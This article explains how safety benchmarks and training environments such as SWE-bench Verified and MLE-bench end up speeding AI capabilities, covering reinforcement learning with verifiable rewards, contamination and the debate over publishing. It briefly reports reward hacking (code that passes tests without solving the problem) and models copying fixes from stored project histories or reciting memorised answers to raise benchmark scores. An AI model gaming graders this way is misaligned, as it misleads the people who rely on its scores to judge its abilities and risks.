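# When benchmarks, datasets and training environments made for AI safety speed up AI capabilities

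## How a safety test can become a way to train better models

AI safety researchers publish tests, labelled datasets and practice tasks for AI models. Some want to know whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out AI research without human help. Others want models that make fewer mistakes, or whose work a machine can check. AI companies can download the same files, and tasks that measure a skill can often be used to teach it. A release meant to reduce danger can therefore make models more capable, sometimes by a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Safety researchers have argued for years over when such releases are worth making. The answer depends on what the makers intended, what developers did with the release, and what would have happened without it.

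A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A benchmark that tests for skills that could cause severe harm is called a dangerous-capability evaluation. A training environment consists of a task, a setting in which the model can act (such as a folder of code or a simulated website) and an automatic grader, whose scores developers use to change the model. The same files can often serve as both a benchmark and a training environment.

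### One coding task, from prompt to update

An early coding benchmark shows how this works. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 974 short Python problems. The Google Research team wanted to measure programming skill, not safety. Crowd workers wrote each problem, a solution and three tests. One problem asks for a function that decides whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The number 73 qualifies because it is one less than twice 37. The prompt includes the tests, which require the function to return false for 70 and 23 and true for 73.

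The model's code reverses the digits, doubles the result, subtracts one and compares that with the original number. A program runs the code on the three numbers. All three outputs match the expected answers, so the attempt passes without a human having to read it. If the task is used only as a test, the last step is to count the problems solved. The largest model that Austin and colleagues tried found solutions to 59.6% of the test problems after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

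A developer who wants to train the model can use these scores for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the reversal problem and three pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.375. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the average for its group. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, uses a version that subtracts the group's average from each score, so a passing attempt here gets +0.625 and a failing one gets −0.375. The update makes the text of the passing attempts more probable and the text of the failing ones less probable, and training then moves on to other problems. If all eight attempts had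 passed, or all had failed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as success. The Olmo 3 developers tried two rules, one rewarding the share of tests passed and the other giving 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. On the reversal problem, a function that always answers "false" would score two thirds under the first rule and 0 under the second. A function that answers "true" only for 73 would get full marks under both without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, a top concern among the 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs whom Barber and Denain interviewed for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

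A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from a mechanical check, such as a unit test or a proof checker, with no human judgement. Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and wrote the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)\big]$$

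Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The check $v$ gives a fixed reward (they chose 10) if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

The Tülu 3 team took its training material largely from benchmarks. It used the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a harder set, and added about 15,000 instructions with constraints that a program can check. The team posed the maths questions in the same format as the tests, and for MATH it reused the test's logic for marking answers. Training on each kind of task raised scores on the matching test. The average across all the team's evaluations did not reliably rise, and it typically fell as the model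 moved further from its starting point. This is good evidence that training against a grader can improve the skill it measures, but much weaker evidence that it improves performance on other tasks. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) nevertheless describes this stage of Tülu 3 as a precursor of modern reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

### Exam and practice material in one package

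Toolmakers now design for this overlap. Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training models, states in its documentation that "RL environments and agent evals are the same abstraction". Both consist of a dataset, a program that runs the model through the task, and scoring rules, so developers can use one definition for training and evaluation. Barber and Denain add that developers can also collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. An employee of one environment start-up told them that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

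Researchers also treat evaluations as training environments. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) presents environments designed for evaluation as effective for training too. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), lists PaperBench and MLE-bench among its environments, though both began as tests of machine-learning work.

Some benchmarks are still poor training material. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the current model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Models that fail every task in a benchmark can't learn from it until they improve by other means. Training on a benchmark that covers a small part of a field may improve models only on that part. And a grader that is accurate enough to rank models may still have loopholes that a model will find over thousands of training attempts.

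### Four channels

A release can speed up capabilities through four channels, and a precaution that closes one of them may leave the rest open.

A safety test can give developers a score to improve. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, observed that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". They offered this as a reason to build safety benchmarks, but benchmarks can have the same effect on other research. Developers can also use test scores to choose a model without training on the tasks. Lambert and colleagues, for example, saved their model every 40 to 100 steps and kept the copy that did best on their development evaluations.

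A benchmark can also supply training data directly. Austin and colleagues set aside 374 of their problems for training and 500 for testing. Training on the 374 took only 100 steps and raised test scores by about ten percentage points at most model sizes. Developers can also train on a benchmark by accident, when its questions or answers end up in the text they collect from the web. This is called contamination. It can raise a score without raising the skill, so it is more certain to make the benchmark less accurate than to improve the model. Benchmark makers guard against contamination with a held-out set, which is a set of test tasks they keep private. Developers can still work to raise their score on a held-out set without ever seeing its questions.

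A safety test can also give developers a training environment, or a method for building more of them. Barber and Denain mostly heard prices between $200 and $2,000 per task, and one interviewee said a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000. A free environment saves a developer that money and the many rounds of work needed to make a grader hard to cheat. The method can be worth more than the tasks, because once someone has shown how to turn a public code repository and its failing tests into a graded exercise, others can do the same with other repositories. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, are exercises of this kind.

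The last channel is attention and investment. A striking result can persuade investors, executives and researchers that AI is further along than they thought, which brings more money into the field. Keeping the tasks secret does not prevent this, because a graph of the results is enough to persuade them. Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) names this channel and the measure-to-raise channel as the two main ways better information about models could speed progress. He thinks most of the acceleration comes through interest and investment, because recent progress owed more to scale and efficiency than to researchers' detailed knowledge of what models could do.

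### Side effects, and what would have happened anyway

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general capability gain that safety work causes as a by-product a "capabilities externality". In their example, a researcher sets out to improve on model A. Model B does better on a safety metric but has no more general ability, while model C improves on both. The externality is model C's extra general ability. Its effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model can act more safely or more destructively. They recommend that researchers measure and report both safety and general capability. This works well for a new training method, which its inventors can test before they publish. But most of the externality from a benchmark or an environment arises later, in other people's training runs, which the makers cannot see.

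Even a gain that everyone can see may overstate a release's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a lab trains on a public environment and its model gains ten points, but the lab's own staff would have finished a similar environment three months later. The release then only brought the gain forward by three months. Such substitutes are common enough, because model developers have in-house teams building environments, and one founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" recently. Ideas have substitutes too. Christiano points out that people independently discovered chain of thought, the trick of having a model write out its reasoning, several times within two months of the release of GPT-3. The benefits of a release need the same adjustment, because if somebody else would have published the same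 warning a month later, the release only brought the warning forward by a month.

Many safety researchers approach the question of how much acceleration to accept through differential progress, which means advancing protective technology faster than dangerous technology, rather than speeding or slowing both. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that the world probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would fail somewhere, and for some technologies a single failure is fatal. But people can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and in what order. He called the resulting policy "differential technological development". In biotechnology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Developments that help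 attack and defence equally are generally neutral for security.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied this idea to AI research, where they want safety to improve relative to general capability. By that standard, a benchmark that speeds up capabilities a little can still be worth releasing if it speeds up safety more. The standard does not determine which technologies count as protective and which as dangerous. In the same passage, Bostrom put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that it could help with other dangers and that people would have to face its own risks at some point anyway.

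### Whether capability benchmarks are safety work

On AI safety forums, this dispute is sharpest over tests of useful skills such as programming or machine-learning research. Critics say developers can use these tests to see where to improve. They argue that a safety researcher learns little of practical use from a model's score on machine-learning tasks, while a company trying to automate machine-learning research learns exactly where its model falls short. Some add that working on benchmarks has been a core way to make AI more capable for over a decade. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) listed faster AI development as the first downside and wondered whether a test score could ever create enough political pressure to matter. Commenters replied more bluntly that companies had already reported worrying test results and released the models anyway.

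Defenders answer that developers already have internal tests and the public seldom sees the results, so developers learn little from a published benchmark while everyone else learns a good deal. A government that wants a rule to take effect at a certain level of capability also needs a way to measure that level. Benchmark makers give similar reasons. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), for example, presents the organisation's tests as a way to answer questions that will determine AI's impact on the world.

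Christiano made the fullest case for publication. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), a testing group that he had encouraged from its beginnings, but he spoke only for himself. He argued that the people pushing AI forward fastest already have a good feel for what models can do, while policymakers and other outsiders have more to learn. Those developers are also already running short of computing power, money and trained staff, so more excitement speeds them up less and less. He also thought that early investment uses up easy gains, so speeding up progress by a day now, through better AI agents, might slow it by half a day later. He guessed that a day in that later period, when systems are very powerful, would be about twice as valuable for technical safety work, which would make the loss and the gain cancel out. Overall, he put the benefits of sharing information at five to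 ten times the harm from acceleration, and called this a wild guess.

Nobody has measured that ratio, and the industry has changed since Christiano made his guess in July 2023. Training on tasks with verifiable answers became popular with OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year. A company with that budget hardly depends on a free benchmark, but it would not consider spending so much if it already had all the good tasks it wanted. The defenders' point about internal tests is therefore a strong reply to the worry that benchmarks show developers their weaknesses, but a weaker reply to the worry that they provide practice material for fixing them.

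## SWE-bench Verified: from risk measure to training target

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that involve repairing real software. OpenAI published it in August 2024 to help judge how dangerous its models were becoming. AI companies soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model, and researchers built tens of thousands of training tasks in the same format. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and asked other developers to do the same.

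### How a software repair becomes a graded task

The 500 tasks come from an older benchmark, *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. People report a fault in a program there in an "issue", and a programmer who has fixed it submits the new code in a "pull request". The team, most of them at Princeton University, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

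OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression $2x/(x-1)$. A model gets the text of this report and a copy of SymPy from before the human repair, and has to fix the bug by changing the code. A program then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it. Here they check that `kernS` returns the right expression. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, and catch repairs that break something else. An attempt succeeds only if it passes both sets.

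This is much closer to a programmer's job than writing a single short function. The average project in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human repair changes 33 of them. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

The Princeton team wanted to encourage progress as well as measure it. Jimenez and colleagues described advances on the benchmark as steps towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". They said their method would work on any Python project on GitHub with little human effort. They also released 19,000 more issues and their repairs, from 37 other projects, as training data for open models. This data came without working copies of the software, so developers could train a model to imitate the human repairs but could not easily grade the model's own attempts.

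### Why OpenAI refined the benchmark

OpenAI instead used SWE-bench to assess risk. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models, included a category for model autonomy, meaning how well a model can act without human help. The ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key component of the Medium risk level in that category, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of that ability. OpenAI found that SWE-bench underestimated what models could do, which gives false reassurance when a test is used to assess risk.

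Some tests were so specific that they failed correct repairs. Some issues were too vague for anyone to work out what the tests required. Sometimes the software for a task did not install properly, so even a perfect repair would fail. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with exact wording, which the library's programmers had settled in a discussion that the model could not read.

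OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to review 1,699 random tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a correct fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of them gave a 2 or 3 on either question or flagged another serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the most time-consuming ones as it could and picking the rest at random. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

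OpenAI and the SWE-bench team also rebuilt the program that runs the tests. Each task ran in a Docker container, a sealed package that holds a piece of software and everything it needs. This made the benchmark easier to run and the results more reliable.

Using the best publicly available agent program, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Some of this increase could have come from a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed tasks that nobody could solve. This correction was useful for tracking risk, because GPT-4o was much better at this work than its original score indicated.

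OpenAI published the 500 tasks, the developers' ratings and the rating instructions. It warned that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen some of the tasks already, and that the benchmark covered only a small part of the Medium risk level. It did not list as a limitation that AI developers might use the benchmark to make models more capable.

### How it became a target

A training target is a benchmark on which developers work to raise their models' scores, whether or not they train on its tasks. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, two OpenAI staff described how SWE-bench Verified became one. Olivia Watkins, a researcher on the company's evaluation team, called it one of the "North Star" benchmarks for progress in coding. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said that benchmarks become popular when they measure something important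 and models get perhaps 20% right, because people then have a starting point for improving their models. She also attributed SWE-bench Verified's popularity to its convenience, since a computer can run the tests and add up the results without human help.

The benchmark also suited OpenAI's commercial work. Glaese's teams included the one behind Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the human data team that had helped create SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies use coding benchmarks to decide which AI tools to buy. A developer therefore had good reasons to raise its score even if nobody there cared about the Preparedness Framework.

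### Practice tasks in the same format

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the first training environment to apply the Princeton team's method to other projects. Unlike the 2023 training set, SWE-Gym includes software that runs and tests that can grade an attempt. It has 2,438 tasks from 11 projects, none of them among the 12 in SWE-bench. Pan and Wang's team used SWE-bench's scripts to extract the tasks and to check that each human repair made more tests pass, but still spent about 200 hours setting up the software. They then had GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, kept 491 successful attempts, and trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to imitate them.

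Later teams avoided most of the labour. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) started from recorded code changes, whether or not anyone had written an issue about them. An AI model wrote the missing issues, and wrote new tests where the project had none. Jain and colleagues took the idea of the fail-to-pass test from SWE-bench. They trained only on the 4,578 tasks (out of 8,135) whose projects do not appear in SWE-bench.

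Several of SWE-bench's makers then reversed its method in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), creating tasks by adding faults to working programs. They inserted the faults with AI models or simple automatic edits, and kept every fault that made a passing test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 in computing costs, or less than three cents a task, and about 20 hours of one author's time. Barber and Denain heard industry prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, presumably for more demanding work. *SWE-smith* checks repairs the same way SWE-bench does, but leaves out SWE-bench's 12 projects. Yang and colleagues also used OpenAI's ratings of 1,699 tasks to train a model that estimates difficulty, which rated their artificial faults about as hard as the real ones in SWE-bench.

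Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Meta, borrowed much less from SWE-bench in *SWE-RL*. They collected millions of public pull requests and rewarded a model for writing repairs that resembled the human ones, without running the projects' code during training. A program scored the similarity from 0 to 1, or gave −1 if the model's answer was in the wrong format. They used SWE-bench to evaluate the trained model and to decide which projects to keep out of the training data, but its tests played no part in the reward.

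*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), from the cloud company Nebius, is the largest of these collections with working software and real faults. It has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. To discard issues that were too vague, the team adapted OpenAI's instructions for human reviewers into a prompt for three AI models. They also used OpenAI's human ratings to compare versions of the filter. With the prompt they chose, a model's judgments matched the human ratings on only 65% of issues. They did not run a full training experiment, so they report no gain.

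| Environment | Tasks | Model trained | Share of SWE-bench Verified solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0% before, 20.6% after |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0% before, 34.4% after |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.8% before, 40.2% after |
| SWE-RL | a selection from about 11 million pull requests | Llama 3.3 70B | 41.0% after |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | none | no training run |

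These scores can't be used to rank the environments, because the teams used different agent programs and different amounts of training, and SWE-RL's 41.0% comes from generating 500 repairs per task and using tests to help choose one. When Yang and colleagues trained on only 500 successful SWE-smith attempts, their model reached 28.2%, about eight points above the SWE-Gym result and roughly level with R2E-Gym at the same size. Much of SWE-smith's lead therefore came from having more examples and a stronger model to imitate.

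Other developers have since reused the environments. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the training-data company Scale AI, took 593 of its 817 tasks from SWE-Gym and raised a larger Qwen model's score from 9.4% to 22.4%. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the storage needed for SWE-smith's tasks from 295 gigabytes to 13.5, which makes reinforcement learning on them practical for groups with modest equipment. Its own training raised scores by only three to five points.

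*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports the biggest gain, with a model going from 22.0% to 64.0% after training on a large new set of real repairs. In a controlled comparison, the same team found that SWE-smith's data taught a model slightly less than SWE-Gym's, although SWE-smith has 20 times as many tasks. They concluded that real tasks are better for training than invented ones. Jain and colleagues had found almost no difference between real issues (28.0%) and issues written by an AI model (27.8%), but the underlying code changes were real in both cases. Perhaps inventing the fault makes a task less useful for training, while inventing only the description does little harm.

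### How much of the gain was skill

Every team that trained a model on these environments excluded SWE-bench's projects from its training data. The models could not have raised their scores by memorising the answers during that training, so they must have learned something that carries over to unfamiliar code.

Some of what the models learned was how to work as an agent. The smallest model that Pan and colleagues used got stuck repeating the same action in 39.6% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified before training and 21.0% after. The choice of agent program also mattered. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 3.0% when it had to plan its own work and 19.0% when the program gave it fixed steps to follow. Training on SWE-Gym raised the first figure to 15.3%. Training the model on its own successful attempts with the fixed steps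 raised the second only to 19.7%. Much of the headline gain may therefore have come from learning to organise a long task, which is useful but different from knowing how to repair code.

The models in the first three rows of the table also learned from stronger models. Claude and GPT-4o already had the skill, and the environments made it possible to identify their successful attempts and train other models on them. When Pan and colleagues added the trained model's own successes to its training data, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. Learning from stronger models helps developers of open models catch up, but it provides little evidence of how much such environments help the leading companies, which have no stronger model to copy.

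SWE-RL is better evidence on that point, because its model was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for producing repairs that resembled human ones. Wei and colleagues found that the model also improved at five kinds of task it had not trained on, including mathematics and general language understanding, an effect called transfer. A version they trained by imitation on the same pull requests, mixed with other data, got worse on average. Learning to repair software can thus make a model better at reasoning in general. But SWE-RL is also the environment that drew least on SWE-bench, and its reward did not depend on OpenAI's refinement.

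### The retirement in February 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused this slow progress. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

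They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The most common fault was a test that only one particular implementation could pass. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the issue. Other tests checked for features that the issue did not describe. In one SymPy task, the original pull request had fixed three problems, but the description given to the model covered only one of them.

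The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the limit. Latent Space reports that SWE-bench's creators put the limit higher, at 87 to 95%. Both estimates could be right if models can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires.

Models can also solve tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these, a task from the web toolkit Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a setting of that name introduced in a later version of Django. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score gained over the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, so this figure only roughly indicates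 how much memory can raise scores.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the text, fix and tests for each task, and had it spend up to 15 turns prompting each model for details. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. Given only the ID number of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the crucial lines of a fix from a short hint.

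The audit is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. It does not show how many points each model gained from this, because OpenAI reported examples rather than the share of tasks affected. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on recent repairs as on older ones, which suggested that memorization was not helping much at the time.

### Contamination and training are different problems

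Contamination made SWE-bench Verified a worse measure of risk without making models more dangerous. Practice on new tasks in the same format made models better at software engineering, and so more dangerous, but left the benchmark a fair test of their ability. Both can happen to the same model, and a single score of 80.9% does not show how much each contributed.

The causes differ too. The answers to SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed, because they come from public projects, which AI companies train on. Benchmark makers sometimes mark their files with a "canary string" so that developers can filter them out of training data, but as Glaese pointed out, ordinary code on GitHub has no marker. Models would have been trained on many of these fixes even if nobody had turned them into a test, although the benchmark's popularity put more copies of the answers online.

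In 2024 OpenAI worried that a faulty benchmark would make its models look too weak. By 2026 the remaining faulty tests still did this, while remembered answers made the models look too strong. Nobody knows which error was larger for a given model, so the SWE-bench Verified score had become a poor basis for deciding whether the model had reached a risk level.

### The replacement had similar faults

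OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had tested it for contamination and found far fewer signs that models had memorized the tasks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months of the benchmark's release.

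Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review. An independent audit of the whole benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counts tasks whose tests accept an incomplete repair.

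A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must also have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through lax tests, good guesses or knowledge of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Such copying is neither contamination nor skill at repairing software, and testers can prevent it. Epoch AI deletes each project's later history and cuts off the network before a test begins, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

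Even so, the rise on SWE-bench Pro is hard to explain without a real improvement in skill. The score rose by 57 points, and broken tasks could account for at most 30 of them, if every one had gone from a fail to a pass. Copied answers could account for some of the remaining 27, but models were also getting better at longer programming tasks over the same months. The leading companies do not publish what they train on, so it is unknown how much of that improvement came from practice tasks in the SWE-bench format.

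Ganhotra concludes that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. OpenAI's experience suggests that these audits would have to be ongoing. Its reviewers missed many faults in 2024 that were much easier to see two years later, when they could compare a test with a strong model's best attempt.

### What OpenAI's refinement added

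When OpenAI announced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it called SWE-bench one of the most popular test suites for software engineering, and the best agents had already reached 20% on the full set and 43% on SWE-bench Lite. The Princeton team had published the method, the scripts and a training set the year before. SWE-Gym drew on those scripts, and Pan and colleagues did not need OpenAI's ratings to build its tasks. If OpenAI had kept SWE-bench Verified to itself, the training environments would probably have appeared at about the same time.

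The ratings played minor roles in later environments. Yang and colleagues used them to check the difficulty of tasks they had already made. Badertdinov and colleagues used them to choose a filter, but have not shown that the filter improves training. The containers may have helped more because they made it easier to run many attempts at once, although a team building a training environment would have had to solve that problem anyway.

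OpenAI's larger contribution was to make the benchmark a better measure of progress. By OpenAI's own strict rule, about two thirds of the original tasks were vague, unfair or otherwise faulty, so a team that improved its model would have seen less of the improvement in its score. Every team in the table that trained a model reported results on the cleaned set. Somebody else might have produced a similar set, because the makers of the agent program Agentless had identified problems with the benchmark at around the same time. But OpenAI's version took roughly 5,000 expert reviews, which a university group would have struggled to pay for. The cleaned set probably sped up work on coding agents by making progress easier to see. Nobody has estimated by how much, and given the commercial demand for coding tools, developers would probably have found another measure before long.

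OpenAI could have measured GPT-4o more accurately without publishing anything, so the safety case for publishing has to rest on what other people gained. Anthropic and other developers reported scores on the same tasks, and outside testers such as Epoch AI could run them too, so the public could compare companies' models. That comparison was fairly informative for about a year and a half, but Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

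## Tests of AI research ability: MLE-bench and METR's time horizon

An AI model that can do machine-learning research could help its developers build a stronger model, which could do the research better still. OpenAI published a test of this ability, MLE-bench, in October 2024, along with the code and tasks needed to run it. METR, the testing group that began as ARC Evals, introduced another, its "time horizon" measure, in March 2025 and kept many of the tasks private. Other teams soon built agents and a training environment around MLE-bench. The dispute about METR's measure is mostly about its graph, which people can read without seeing the tasks.

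### Kaggle competitions as a warning sign

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a set of data. To understand the risk that automated engineers would speed up AI research, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tests for AI agents. They warned that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the leading models much faster than human researchers could, and faster than people could learn to secure and control them. They suggested using the benchmark to measure autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the similar policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

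The team started with 5,673 finished competitions, dropped the less carefully vetted ones and screened the remaining 586 by hand. In one of the 75 they chose, entrants predict how mRNA vaccines degrade. An agent gets the description and data, a computer with one graphics processor, and 24 hours. It has to write code that trains a model, then submit the model's predictions. A program scores the predictions and works out where the score would have placed among the human entrants. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a place in the top 10% earns a bronze medal. The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal. This is a demanding standard, because only nine people have ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions, though the agents could use newer techniques than many of the entrants had.

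The best combination of model and agent program in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, which was made for Kaggle competitions. It won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose programs, which tended to stop early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although they had a full day. Readers could see from these results that a better agent program would raise the score without any change to the model.

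Chan and colleagues found little sign that GPT-4o was remembering old solutions. When they rewrote every description to hide which competition it came from, GPT-4o scored 8.4%, compared with 8.5% on the original descriptions.

Chan and colleagues said in an ethics statement that they were releasing MLE-bench to support research into what agents can do and to make acceleration risks at AI labs more transparent. They also supplied seven extra competitions for developing agents, so that developers would not tune their agents to the test. The extra competitions made the test more accurate, but they also made it easier to improve agents at the skill that worried the team. The team thought scores might rise as fast as they had on SWE-bench, and gave this as a reason to start measuring early.

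### Agents built to win medals

Scores on MLE-bench rose, partly because researchers used the benchmark to design better agents. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo and colleagues (2025), mostly from Meta, treated an agent as a search through possible programs. The agent drafts programs, edits them, and chooses which to work on next. The team compared several ways of editing and choosing. The best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite, the benchmark's 22 easiest competitions, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

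*MLE-STAR* (Nam and colleagues, 2025), from Google, describes an agent that searches the web for suitable models, then tests which part of its program affects the score most and concentrates its edits there. It won medals in 64% of the Lite competitions. Part of that result came from a stronger underlying model, but when MLE-STAR and AIDE both used Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR still won medals in about 44%, compared with about 26% for AIDE. Later in the year, *AutoMLGen* (2025) described MLE-bench as the usual test of this skill, and *The FM Agent* (2025) reported beating every agent in its comparison on all of the benchmark's measures.

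These projects mainly improved the program around a model. Developers can use *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang and colleagues, 2025) to train the model itself, either through reinforcement learning or by collecting successful attempts for it to imitate. It contains more than 200 Kaggle competitions, many of them from MLE-bench, and gives the agent feedback after each attempt. The published results compare eight existing models, so they don't show how much training on MLE-Dojo would help.

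All this is clear evidence that MLE-bench became a training target, but weaker evidence that the benchmark brought automated AI research closer. Kaggle competitions come with clean data, a clear question and a score to maximise. Researchers at an AI company often have to work out the question and the score for themselves, as Chan and colleagues acknowledged. An agent could become very good at Kaggle without learning to do that.

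MLE-bench also had substitutes. AIDE's makers were reporting results on Kaggle competitions in April 2024, six months before MLE-bench came out, and another team released DSBench, which also uses Kaggle competitions, in September. OpenAI's version was harder, covered more types of problem, and let everyone compare results on the same measure. Without it, researchers would probably have built similar agents and tested them on something else, though they might have taken longer to find out which ideas worked.

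### How METR turns task times into a time horizon

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) came out a month after MLE-bench and is closer to the work of an AI lab. Its seven research-engineering tasks include using small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours each, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The ranking depended on how long they had, and METR built its next measure around time.

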